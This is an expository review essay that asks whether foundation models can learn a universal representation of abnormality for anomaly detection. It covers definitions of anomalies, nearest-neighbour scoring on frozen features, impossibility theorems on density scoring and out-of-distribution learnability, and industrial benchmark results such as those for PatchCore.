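# Can foundation models learn a universal representation of abnormality that transfers across domains?

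## What an anomaly is and what could transfer

Anomaly detection means finding items in a dataset that differ from what is normal there in a way someone cares about. Banks use it on card payments, and network operators use it on logins. Factories look for scratched or incomplete parts, hospitals for lesions on scans, and security staff for fights and accidents on camera footage. Each of these fields or data sources is a domain. Engineers have usually built a new detector for each domain because both the data and what counts as normal vary between domains.

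Foundation models are large models pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. They have led researchers to look for a single model that recognises abnormality even in domains absent from its training data. Whether such a model is possible depends partly on what "abnormal" means and partly on what the model would transfer to a new domain.

### Rarity and relevance

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". It models normal behaviour in an application as a probability distribution with density p⁺(x), and x is an anomaly when p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a small threshold. If nearly all payments on a card are under £200 and come from one city, a payment of £4,000 from another continent has a very low density and falls below the threshold.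 A detector has to estimate p⁺ from examples, usually only normal ones, because labelled anomalies are scarce and rarely cover all the ways things can go wrong.

Low density captures only rarity. Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, points out that people who look for anomalies want things that are both rare and interesting. A photograph with an odd background may be very improbable even though nobody cares about the background. Unlike rarity, interest has no mathematical definition, because it depends on the purposes of whoever runs the detector. In one hospital's records, a cancer patient who survived for decades and a mistyped date of birth can be equally improbable, but a medical researcher wants to find the patient and a records clerk wants to find the typing error.

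Some authors distinguish anomalies from outliers and novelties. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, a dog among photographs of cats is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a newly created breed is a novelty. All three have low density under the distribution of ordinary cats. Ruff and colleagues use one word for all of them because the methods for finding them are essentially the same.

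Both density and relevance depend on the setting. A day with a mean temperature below freezing is an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but ordinary in Antarctica, so the density has to be conditional on the place. A pedestrian on a road is relevant to people monitoring traffic but not to people looking for robberies, even if the person walks the same way in both videos. This counts as abnormal in TAD, a collection of traffic videos, but as normal in UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos for crime detection. *Towards Multi-Domain Learning for Generalizable Video Anomaly Detection* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) identified this as one of several label conflicts between video collections.

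A good enough model could sometimes infer what counts as abnormal from the scene, for example by recognizing the kind of road and learning that people are abnormal on freeways but not on quiet streets. However, the footage may not show which rule is in force. *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection under Weak Supervision* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants an alarm for people without masks only during a flu outbreak. The paper therefore writes the label as y = F(v, z), where v is the video and z is the current definition of an anomaly. Once both are fixed, the label is the same in every domain. A detector that receives only v must give the same footage of an unmasked visitor the same score whether or not there is an outbreak, so the score will be wrong in one of the two cases.

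Factory images have milder versions of the same problem. Luo, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *INP-Former++* that the normal background in hazelnut photographs resembles the defects in cable photographs. *AnomalyClaw* (2026) treats this as the general situation across visual inspection, medical imaging, road scenes and remote sensing, with each domain having its own definition of an anomaly and its own distribution of normal images.

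### From an input to a score

Raw data are a poor basis for judging rarity or relevance. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a white cat that, pixel by pixel, resembles a dog more than it resembles other cats. If cats were the normal class, a detector that compared pixels would accept the dog and might flag the white cat. The usual remedy is to compare more meaningful features, which foundation models supply.

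*Reflections on Foundation Models* (Stanford CRFM, 2021) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, the training task comes from the data themselves, such as predicting a hidden part of an image from the rest, so nobody has to label them. GPT-4 is a foundation model for text. CLIP, which appears often in this literature, learned from pairs of images and captions to produce similar outputs for an image and its caption. Meta's DINOv3 trained on images alone, and *DINOv3* (Siméoni et al., 2025) reports that the model outperforms specialised systems on a broad range of visual tasks without further training.

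A detector takes a representation from such a model, also called features, which is the list of numbers the model computes from an input. One version of DINOv3 cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and, according to *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026), produces 768 numbers for each patch. An image 224 pixels on a side gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, or about 150,000 numbers in total. Models of this type also produce one summary vector for the whole image. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) stresses that most downstream systems read the patch vectors. This suits defect detection, since a hairline crack may barely change the summary vector.

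The second step turns features into a score. Ren, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection*, write the whole procedure as z = φ(x) followed by ŷ = τ(z), where φ is the foundation model and τ here stands for whatever small detector reads the features. (In another arrangement, the user simply asks a multimodal model whether the item is abnormal.) The k-nearest-neighbour score is the simplest such detector. It needs a set of normal references, meaning examples that someone knows or assumes to be normal, and it is the average distance between the features of the new item and those of its k closest references:

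s(x) = (1/k) · Σ ‖φ(x) − φ(rᵢ)‖, summed over the k closest references rᵢ.

Hoshen describes an early experiment by Bergman and colleagues that did this with k = 2. The features were frozen, meaning they came from a network left unchanged after its training on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The score beat the best detectors of the time and worked on aerial and scientific pictures, which ImageNet does not contain. The same method also works on data other than images. When Michael and colleagues took human proteins as normal and used features from a model pretrained on protein sequences, a random virus protein scored higher than a random human protein 98.7% of the time.

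### Three things a model could carry over

Results like these show that something transfers. They leave open what it is, and there are three quite different candidates.

The most ambitious candidate is a fixed pattern of abnormality, the same everywhere. Gao and Wang (2026), in *One Language-Free Foundation Model Is Enough for Universal Vision Anomaly Detection*, give it a very plain form. Their detector has two vectors in feature space, n for "normal" and a for "anomalous", and for an item with features z it computes

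score = exp(cos(a, z)/T) / [exp(cos(a, z)/T) + exp(cos(n, z)/T)],

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and T is a constant. The score rises with cos(a, z) − cos(n, z). If a and n have length one, this difference depends only on how far z points along a − n, so the detector amounts to one abnormality direction, a fixed vector that is meant to point towards "abnormal" in every domain. Earlier detectors obtained a and n by feeding phrases such as "damaged" and "perfect" into CLIP's text model. Gao and Wang learn the vectors directly from labelled pictures of defects. They use one pair for whole images and another for patches, and they repeat this at each layer of the network that they read, but every pair stays the same when the detector moves to a new domain.

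Such a detector needs nothing from the new domain, but it gives the same features the same score in every domain. Gao and Wang acknowledge that their vectors work for common anomalies such as scratches and holes but less well for anomalies that exist only relative to a normal example, such as a missing cell in a battery. A tray with three cells looks normal unless one knows that there should be four.

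A less demanding candidate is a rule for comparison. The new domain supplies a few normal references, and the model has learned to judge whether a new item differs from them in a way that matters. For example, *MetaUAS* trains on a synthetic dataset to find what has changed between two images, then marks the anomalous region in a picture from any domain, given one normal picture for comparison. The training has to teach it to tolerate some differences, such as the object sitting at another angle in the reference. Because the references come from the new domain, the same item can get a low score in one place and a high score in another. A pedestrian would be unremarkable if the references showed people on a shopping street, but would stand out if they showed an empty freeway. References show what usually happens in the domain, but they give little indication of which departures from it the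 user would want to know about.

The most modest possibility is that only the features transfer. The foundation model serves as a general-purpose encoder, and engineers build a new model of normality for each domain. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) takes this approach. A pretrained vision model turns images into features, and a second network learns to reconstruct those features from normal images in the domain. Because the second network has trained only on normal images, it reconstructs defects badly, and the size of the error gives the anomaly score. The nearest-neighbour score also belongs here, although it compares an item with references, because it relies on the quality of the features alone. Its distance weighs all differences in the features equally, and it has not been trained on other domains to ignore some of them.

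Only the fixed pattern is a universal representation of abnormality in the strict sense, because only there do the features themselves mark an item as abnormal. A comparison rule that works everywhere would be very useful, but it is weaker, since it is a universal procedure whose results depend on local references. The literature often calls both universal. *MetaUAS* has "Universal" in its full title and needs a normal picture from each new setting. *Semantic Iterative Reconstruction* (2026) describes a "one-shot universal" detector for medical images that learns what is normal from a single normal picture. Luo and colleagues use "universal anomaly detection" for several training setups, in all of which the detector models normality from examples. Gao and Wang apply the word to a detector that can run with or without references. A claim of universality is therefore hard to interpret without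 knowing what the detector received from the target domain. Separately, the theorem in *No Free Lunch* (2023) by Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen counts against any one detector for all anomalies.

### What the detector gets to see

Researchers use "shots" to describe how many training examples a detector gets from the target domain. In zero-shot testing it gets none. In few-shot testing it gets a handful of normal examples. *Real-IAD Variety* (2025), a benchmark of industrial parts, allows one or four, and Gao and Wang use one, two or four. In full-shot testing the detector gets a complete training set of normal examples, often a hundred or more for each product.

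In anomaly detection, "zero-shot" usually means that the model was trained on labelled defects, but in different products from those it is tested on. *GenAU* (Zhou, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) follows this common protocol. It fine-tunes a model on the test portion of MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products, because only that portion contains defects with labels and outlines. It then tests the model, unchanged, on three other industrial collections. The paper notes that a more precise name for this is detection under a shift in object category.

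The strength of zero-shot evidence for a fixed pattern thus depends on how much the test data differ from the training data. A model that learns from one set of factory parts and succeeds on another may have learned what factory damage looks like, which is useful but much narrower than abnormality in general. Gao and Wang also train on industrial defects and test on brain scans, skin lesions and polyps. Similarity between the domains is a less likely explanation for success there, but still a possible one, because a lesion and a stain are both irregular patches on a fairly uniform surface.

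A detector can also get information about the target domain from the test data. *Cross-Encoder Anchor Refinement for Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection* (2026) groups detectors by what they need, and some that use no labelled data or references from the target domain still need other test items. MuSc, for example, scores unlabelled test images against one another. If most of them are normal, the batch serves as a reference set, and a good result is evidence for detection by comparison rather than for a fixed pattern of abnormality. Even a single image can provide its own reference. Luo and colleagues observe that most anomalies are local, so the undamaged parts of an image show what the damaged part should look like.

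### Measuring a detector

Most papers in this field report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal item, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The figure for virus proteins above is an AUROC. Because AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are, it is convenient for comparing domains but can give a poor idea of how useful a detector would be in practice.

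Suppose that 10 of 1,000 items are anomalous, and that a detector has 90% recall (it finds 90% of the anomalies) and a 10% false-positive rate (it raises an alarm for 10% of normal items). It finds 9 of the 10 anomalies but also raises 99 false alarms on the 990 normal items. Only 9 of its 108 alarms are correct, a precision of about 8%. A detector with this operating point can easily have an AUROC of 90%. On 500 anomalies and 500 normal items, the same detector would raise 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 90%.

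Many test collections look more like the balanced case. Liu and colleagues count 950 videos with an anomaly among the 1,900 in UCF-Crime. In the case with 10 anomalies, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 10% to about 0.9% at the same recall for half of the alarms to be right.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and papers often report it as average precision. It falls sharply when anomalies are rare and false alarms are many. *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) explains that the chance level of AUPR is the share of anomalies in the data. An AUPR of 30% is therefore thirty times the chance level when 1% of items are anomalous, but below it when half are. Comparing AUPR across domains requires knowing that share for each.

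Researchers disagree about which measure to trust. Gao and Wang prefer AUPR for locating defects pixel by pixel, because a scratch may cover only a tiny part of the image. According to *Resolving power* (2023), when the curves of two detectors cross, AUPR favours the one that does better at low false-positive rates, though estimates of the curve are imprecise for small samples with few anomalies. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the widespread belief that AUPR is generally better for imbalanced data, and shows that it can unduly reward improvements in subgroups where positive cases are more common. In a test that pooled several domains, AUPR would give extra credit for progress in the domain where anomalies were most common.

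A user cannot choose an alarm threshold from either number, because both depend only on the order of the scores within one test set. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC in each of two factories and still need a different threshold in each. Someone who installs it in a third factory, with no labelled anomalies, has to choose the threshold without knowing how many false alarms it will cause.

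## Mathematical arguments about a single detector for everything

Several researchers have tried to prove whether one detector can work everywhere. Most results are negative, but each rules out only a particular kind of detector under particular assumptions. The best-known result concerns the most modest of the three arrangements, in which a foundation model supplies features and a simple density or distance score computed from them measures abnormality.

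### How irrelevant attributes hide an anomaly

*No Free Lunch* introduces its theorem with the example of an explorer inspecting stones in a mine. One stone is the largest, another the hardest, and a third the softest. To rank the stones by how unusual they are overall, the explorer has to consider every attribute, and each added attribute makes the ranking less sensitive to an oddity in any of the others.

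In the mathematical version, each item has d attributes. Among normal items the attributes are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Anomalies have the same distribution except that their first attribute is shifted by Δ standard deviations, like a very hard stone of ordinary size and weight. The detector is given the exact normal distribution but not which attribute is shifted, and it flags items whose likelihood under that distribution falls below a threshold.

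The logarithm of that likelihood is

log p(x) = −½‖x‖² − (d/2)·log 2π,

where ‖x‖² = x₁² + … + x_d² is the squared distance from the centre of the normal data. The second term is the same for every item, so flagging unlikely items means flagging items far from the centre.

For normal items, ‖x‖² has mean d and variance 2d, and for large d it is itself close to Gaussian. A threshold of d + y√(2d) therefore gives a false-positive rate (FPR) that depends only on y. With y = 1.645 it is 5%. For anomalies, ‖x‖² has mean d + Δ² and variance 2d + 4Δ². (One line of the paper gives this mean as 2d + Δ², a slip, since the integral that follows uses d + Δ².) The true-positive rate (TPR), which is another name for recall, is then approximately

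TPR ≈ Q[ (y√(2d) − Δ²) / √(2d + 4Δ²) ],

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. As d grows, 4Δ² becomes negligible beside 2d, and the quantity in brackets approaches y − Δ²/√(2d). Since Q(y) is the FPR, the gain over the FPR is roughly the small step Δ²/√(2d) times the height of the bell curve at y:

TPR − FPR ≈ Δ² · e^(−y²/2) / √(4πd).

The gain shrinks as 1/√d because the anomaly adds a fixed Δ² to the squared distance, while the random variation of the irrelevant attributes has a standard deviation of about √(2d).

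At an FPR of 5%, a detector guessing at random would find 5% of the anomalies. For a shift of Δ = 3, the exact rates at this FPR are as follows.

| Attributes (d) | Anomalies found (TPR) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 5.7% |

At d = 100, the approximation with Q gives 18% and the final formula gives 12%, because both assume a large d. At d = 10,000, all three agree. The detector would find 85% of the anomalies at that d only if the one relevant attribute shifted by nearly 20 standard deviations instead of 3.

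The paper also shows the effect on the Pima dataset of real medical records, which have eight attributes, including glucose level, insulin and age. Healthy patients are the normal class and patients with diabetes are the anomalies. The researchers added the attributes one at a time, the most relevant first, and scored patients with k-nearest neighbours. AUROC rose up to the fourth attribute and fell with each one after that. Without labelled patients, they would not have known the order or where to stop.

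### Does this rule out a single representation?

Hoshen infers from the theorem that there is "no one foundation model representation that fits all anomaly detection tasks". In Hoshen's example, the normal photographs show many species of bird in varied poses and settings, and the anomalies are birds with very long beaks. Even if a perfect foundation model could output any attribute on request, nobody would know in advance to ask for beak length alone, which would be the ideal representation. The designer would have to ask for many attributes in the hope of including the right one, and variation in the others would then hide the differences in beak length. The list of possible attributes has no end, so Hoshen expects the problem to remain however large the models become.

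He allows one exception, which is prior knowledge about which attributes matter. In one industrial dataset, some boxes should each hold two screws, two washers and two nuts, and an anomalous box may hold only normal parts in the wrong numbers. One team assumed that the mix of parts matters but their order doesn't, so they summarised each image with histograms of its features, and this beat more complex methods. For 3D scans, another team assumed that defects are local, can affect colour or shape, and look the same from any viewpoint. Such priors are easy to find in factories, where staff know how things fail, but much harder to find in scientific discovery, where the interesting anomaly is often one that nobody expected.

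*No Free Lunch* adds a second solution, which is to use labelled anomalies. A classifier trained on them can learn to ignore the irrelevant attributes. In the paper's experiments on images of cars and faces, a linear probe usually did better than the nearest-neighbour score on the same features.

The second exception weakens the conclusion considerably. In the toy model, a classifier that has learned which attribute matters, and in which direction it shifts, finds 91% of the anomalies at a 5% FPR, whether d is 1 or 10,000. The large representation contains everything this classifier needs, and the failure comes from a score that gives every attribute equal weight. The theorem is therefore an argument against combining one representation with one unguided score. It does not rule out a single broad representation with some way of choosing which part to use for each task.

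A model trained on labelled anomalies from many other domains falls between the two cases, because it has labels but none from the target, and the theorem does not cover it. Extending the toy model gives an idea of what such training could achieve. Suppose there are 100 attributes and 100 tasks, and the anomalies in each task shift a different attribute by 3. An abnormality direction that treats all the tasks alike points equally along all 100 axes, so the shift along it is only 3/√100 = 0.3. The detector then finds about 9% of the anomalies, fewer than the 16% that plain distance finds. If the anomalies in every task instead shift the same attribute, such as visible surface damage, a detector using a direction learned on other tasks finds 91% of the anomalies in a new one. Whether abnormality has a direction that transfers thus depends on how much the anomalies of different domains have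 in common, which can only be determined from data.

The paper gives some reason to think that the anomalies of interest are not spread evenly over all possible attributes. It argues that the leading methods are strongly biased towards unusual object categories and deformations, and that this bias helps them on the usual academic benchmarks. A detector that relies on this shared prior can work on many tasks, but it fails when the anomaly of interest is, for instance, a facial expression.

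The assumption that an anomaly shifts only one attribute also matters. If 1% of 10,000 attributes shift by 2 standard deviations each, Δ² is 100 × 4 = 400, and the same distance score finds about 87% of the anomalies. When an anomaly affects a fixed share of the attributes, Δ² grows in proportion to d while the noise grows only as √d, so adding attributes makes detection easier. Virus proteins presumably differ from human ones in many features, which would explain how a nearest-neighbour score could separate them so well without labels. A long beak may change only a few features, which would make it harder to detect this way.

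A different score would not remove the need for assumptions. An isolation forest cuts the data at random places and flags items that end up alone after few cuts. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) compares it with the k-nearest-neighbour score for a single anomaly just beyond the edge of the normal data. The nearest-neighbour score detects the anomaly only if its distance from the normal data exceeds a threshold that grows with k, and the analysis finds the isolation forest better suited to this case.

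*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a more general result. It covers any score that assigns a number to a single item, even one that uses perfect knowledge of the normal distribution. If many different items can share a score, there are anomaly distributions for which the TPR equals the FPR at every threshold. The proof constructs an anomaly distribution in which each score value occurs as often as before but belongs to different items. For example, if rolls of a fair die are normal, every face has a likelihood of 1/6. A loaded die that always lands on six produces the same scores, so a detector that judges one roll at a time by its likelihood cannot detect it.

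This argument proves that no score works against every conceivable anomaly, but not that every score misses an anomaly somebody cares about. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers must state which anomalies a detector is for before comparing detectors. Their conclusion still allows for a detector that is universal over a wide but limited class of anomalies.

### Likelihood depends on the coordinates

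The toy model takes for granted that low density is a sensible sign of an anomaly once the right attributes are in place. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question this too. Their argument starts from the fact that the same data can be written down in many ways. Re-encoding each item x as z = f(x), where f is continuous and reversible, loses no information, but the density changes:

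p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det J_f(x)|.

Here J_f is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches space around x. In one dimension, the determinant is the slope of f. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together.

Suppose the waiting time between calls to a help desk has density e^(−x), with x in minutes. The density is 0.90 at 0.1 minutes and 0.007 at 5 minutes, so a density threshold flags the long wait. If we instead record z = 1 − e^(−x), the share of waits shorter than x, the short wait becomes 0.095 and the long one 0.993. This transformation is reversible, but z is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere and a density threshold can no longer distinguish the two waits. Under weak conditions, the same construction works in any number of dimensions by transforming one attribute at a time, each conditional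 on those before it.

A re-encoding can also reverse the ranking. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for practically any positive score s(x), stretching one axis by the factor p(x)/s(x) gives a reversible re-encoding in which the density at each point equals s(x). In the help-desk example, stretching the axis about ninefold near 0.1 minutes and compressing it more than a hundredfold near 5 minutes gives the short wait a density of 0.1 and the long wait a density of 0.9. A detector with a perfect density model of the new coordinates would then flag the short wait.

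Some methods train a network to give its features a known distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, so that the normal region is defined in advance, but this does not solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, there is always a re-encoding that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a chosen ordinary point and a chosen extreme one.

Nobody re-encodes data this way in practice, but density can mislead in ordinary coordinates too. Le Lan and Dinh built an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them in shades of black, with about one white pixel in a thousand and about one in ten thousand of a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels, but the black pixels are spread over a colour volume a thousand times larger, so their density is just as low. Only the dark grey pixels have a lower density, and a viewer would hardly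 distinguish them from black.

Le Lan and Dinh hold that, given unlimited data, whether an item counts as anomalous should not depend on how it is encoded, since the item itself is the same. Density scoring violates this principle. One can reply that prior knowledge enters through the choice of encoding, and that a foundation model is useful because its features place similar things close together. This reply is consistent with their argument, which implies that "rare in the features of DINOv3" means rare by a standard that comes from the model's pretraining. A good result with those features is therefore evidence about the pretraining as much as about the anomalies.

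The remedy they find most promising is to score items by the ratio p(x)/p_bg(x), where p_bg is the density of a background distribution. Any re-encoding divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. But choosing the background means making an explicit guess about where anomalies lie, and a universal detector would need one guess that works in every domain.

Zhang and colleagues object to part of this. Both papers try to explain a well-known failure, in which generative models trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) assign higher likelihoods to SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For one such model, the likelihood score had an AUROC of 6.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models. They argue that the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, so its true density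 there should be zero, and a density of zero stays zero under any re-encoding. A perfect model would therefore separate the two sets completely.

Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding a trace of random noise to the pixels gives every possible image a positive density, and that in general nobody knows whether anomalies lie outside the range of normal data. The answer probably differs by application. House numbers may well never appear among photographs of animals, but honest customers do sometimes pay £4,000 abroad, so fraudulent and normal payments overlap. Zhang and colleagues prove that when normal and anomalous data overlap, no detector can be free of error, and a wrong density model can even detect anomalies better than the true one.

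Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, measured how often likelihood fails outside images. They trained a separate normalizing flow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on half of the normal data in each of 47 tabular datasets. The flow's mean AUROC was 85.8%, and its average rank of 3.7 was the best among 14 detectors. Misleading likelihoods were rare under their definition, which counts a failure only if most other detectors do better by a clear margin. The yeast dataset does not count as a failure, even though the flow's AUROC there was below 50%, because most of the other detectors also fell below 50%.

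Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of attributes and the correlation between them. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The encodings people usually choose for tables therefore seem far from Le Lan and Dinh's worst case.

The same team applied the method to features of images and texts instead of raw data, and the results varied widely. The AUROC was 95% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on the factory photographs of MVTec-AD, but 58% on SVHN and 50% on imdb, a set of film reviews. The other deep detectors also did poorly on SVHN and imdb. The features for these two datasets may contain the information that separates the anomalies, but with little weight, as in the toy model. They may instead lack that information, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. The study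 supports training a new density model for each dataset, but it does not test a single detector for all of them.

### Which families of tasks one method can learn

The results above concern particular scores. Other work considers any learning method for out-of-distribution detection, which is the problem of recognising inputs from outside the training distribution. With a single normal class, this is essentially anomaly detection.

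Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, treat a task as a pair consisting of a normal distribution and an anomaly distribution. The learner gets n normal examples, S, and no anomalies, and chooses a detector A(S) from some set of possible detectors. If R(h) is the error of detector h on the mixture of normal and anomalous items that it later meets, a family of tasks is learnable when one method A satisfies

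E[ R(A(S)) − min R(h) ] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows,

where the minimum is over the set of detectors. The same ε(n) has to hold for every task in the family, which makes this a precise version of asking for one method that works everywhere.

For the family of all possible tasks, the answer is no unless the set of detectors is trivial, because normal and anomalous items can overlap. The hospital's mask alarm has this problem even if the learner gets normal footage from before the flu outbreak. That footage shows many people without masks and is the same whether or not the task includes an outbreak, so more of it does not help.

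Fang and colleagues prove that even the family of all tasks without overlap is unlearnable under some conditions, one of which is that the set of detectors has limited complexity. For detectors built from standard neural networks, this family is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has little practical value. The theorem is also more favourable to larger networks. This is compatible with the finding that more expressive representations do worse, because the theorem concerns how many detectors a learner can choose from, while the toy model concerns how many attributes a fixed score adds up.

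Their most useful result for foundation models is that a family with a finite number of normal distributions and bounded inputs is learnable if and only if it meets a compatibility condition. For each normal distribution, there must be a single detector that is close to the best possible both on the normal items and on every anomaly distribution that the family combines with them. The hospital's two tasks break this condition because they share the same normal data but treat people without masks differently. When the condition holds, the learner can in effect use the examples to work out which of the known normal distributions it has been given and then apply a suitable detector. The condition allows a general-purpose detector for a fixed list of settings but does not guarantee that it will work in a setting that is not on the list.

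Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm". *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) extends the theory to commonly used evaluation measures and again finds impossibility theorems for some families and conditions for success in others.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the negative results in one respect in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They showed that the family of all tasks in which normal and anomalous data don't overlap is unlearnable even if the learner can choose any detector and the number of examples needed can vary without limit from task to task. If a fraction α of the test items is anomalous, no method can guarantee an error below α(1 − α) on every task in this family. With 10% anomalies, that bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from calling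 everything normal. Garov and Chaudhuri also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when learning is possible.

They then identified extra assumptions that make the problem solvable. One is that normal and anomalous items always lie more than some known distance τ apart. The learner can accept every item within τ of a normal example and reject the rest. It never accepts an anomaly, and it rejects fewer and fewer normal items as examples accumulate. No fixed number of examples is enough for all tasks unless there is also a limit on how widely the normal data spread. The problem is also solvable if the density of the normal or the anomalous data changes smoothly, with a known bound on how fast, or if the normal data fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) and have a proper density there.

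The distance assumption gives foundation models a concrete target, which is to learn features that place every anomaly more than τ from all normal items, with the same τ in every domain. A nearest-neighbour rule using these features and normal references from each domain would then be a universal detector with a single threshold for all domains. A high AUROC in each domain does not guarantee such a threshold. No theorem shows that a current model has these features or that they are impossible for the tasks people care about. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have favourable properties of this kind.

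Collecting unlabelled data from the new domain cannot replace such an assumption. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that keep recalibrating themselves as new items arrive without labels. Its impossibility theorem describes two worlds that produce the same unlabelled data but require different decisions about some of the items. A method that keeps its FPR at or below α in both worlds must miss anomalies in one of them. In the worst case the share it still finds, relative to an ideal detector, is at most

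κ(π) = α / [π + α(1 − π)],

where π is the share of anomalies in the data. With α = 5% and π = 10%, that is about 34%. A method that claims to adapt without losing any detection power therefore needs either labels or a further assumption that tells the two worlds apart.

Detectors such as MuSc, which score unlabelled test images against one another, face the same ambiguity. If a tenth of the parts on a production line suddenly have an extra hole, the images do not show whether the drill is faulty or the factory has started making a new version of the part.

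## Probing frozen image models

The toy model assumes that an anomaly shifts one attribute among many that vary freely. Whether this happens in practice depends on the features real models compute. The simplest test is to run the nearest-neighbour score on the frozen features of a pretrained image model, with normal images as references. This detector has no training on anomalies, so a good result must come from the general pretraining and the stored references.

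### From whole images to patches

Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, ran an early test of ImageNet features, scoring each image by its distance to the nearest normal images in feature space. They treated each class of a labelled image collection in turn as normal and the other classes as anomalies. On CIFAR-10 the method's average AUROC was 92.5%, against 90.1% for the best competitor, which learned from the normal images alone by recognising rotations and shifts. The gap was wider on aerial photographs (92.2% against 83.2%) and on microscope images of blood cells (82.9% against 60.5%). When the normal set mixed several CIFAR-10 classes, its AUROC was only 71.7%.

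Bergman and colleagues used one feature vector per image, which works better for detecting a dog among cats than a scratch on a bottle. *Sub-Image Anomaly Detection with Deep Pyramid Correspondences* (2020) therefore retrieves the normal images that are closest overall, then adds a step that matches the new image with them point by point.

PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, drops the first step and works with patches throughout. It takes features from the middle layers of an ImageNet network, because the last layers have lost local detail and reflect ImageNet's object categories more than factory defects. It averages each patch's features with those of its neighbours and stores the resulting vectors from all normal images in one memory. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank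 Correction* (2026) reports typical sizes of 784 patches per image and some 200,000 stored vectors for a product with 200 to 300 normal images.

PatchCore speeds up the search by keeping only a small part of the memory, sometimes 1%. It builds this subset by repeatedly adding the patch farthest from those already chosen, so that it keeps rare but normal patches. The score of a new image is essentially the largest distance between any of its patches and the closest stored patch, since one defective patch is enough to make a part defective. On MVTec-AD, PatchCore reached an AUROC of up to 99.6% and more than halved the error of the next best method.

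Memory methods are still among the best for factory images. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCon* that PatchCore passes a defective patch as normal if it resembles a single stored vector. Their method instead compares the patch with a weighted average of its five nearest stored vectors. It does this with five differently sampled memories at each of four layers of a frozen DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and combines the results. It trains no network on the factory images. Its AUROC is 99.8% on MVTec-AD, 99.2% on VisA (twelve kinds of object, including circuit boards and foods) and 93.2% on Real-IAD, a larger industrial collection. PatchCore gets 99.1%, 95.1% and 89.4%, and Dinomaly, which trains a network to reconstruct normal features, gets 99.7%, 98.9% and 92.0%.

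Finding the exact pixels of a defect is much harder. ProCon's pixel-level average precision is 73.5% on MVTec-AD and about 50% on the other two datasets. Any method that judges patches one at a time will also miss some defects. *Flownomaly* (2026), another detector that uses patch features, produces an empty anomaly map for a cable with two wires swapped, because each piece of wire looks normal.

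A newer encoder does not always improve nearest-neighbour detection. *ADPretrain* (2025) ran PatchCore on DINOv2 features and got 95.5% on MVTec-AD and 82.8% on VisA, well below the results with the older ImageNet network. Additional pretraining aimed at anomalies raised these figures to 99.0% and 92.9%. Yet *SubspaceAD* (2026) reports 99.5% on MVTec-AD for AnomalyDINO, which also searches for neighbours among DINOv2 patches. Results from the same family of features can therefore vary widely depending on how the detector uses them.

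All these figures come from tests that used a separate memory for each product, built from a full set of normal images. They show that the features transfer from everyday photographs to factory images, but provide little evidence about anomalies other than damage, because the benchmarks contain almost nothing else.

### One attribute at a time

*No Free Lunch* tested other kinds of anomaly using image collections with several labelled attributes, treating one attribute at a time as the anomaly. Cars3D has 17,568 images of 3D car models seen from different heights (elevation) and directions (azimuth). RaFD has 8,040 photographs of people showing different emotions, with the head at different angles. The paper also used 39,829 celebrity photographs from CelebA, labelled by hair colour, hair style and beard style.

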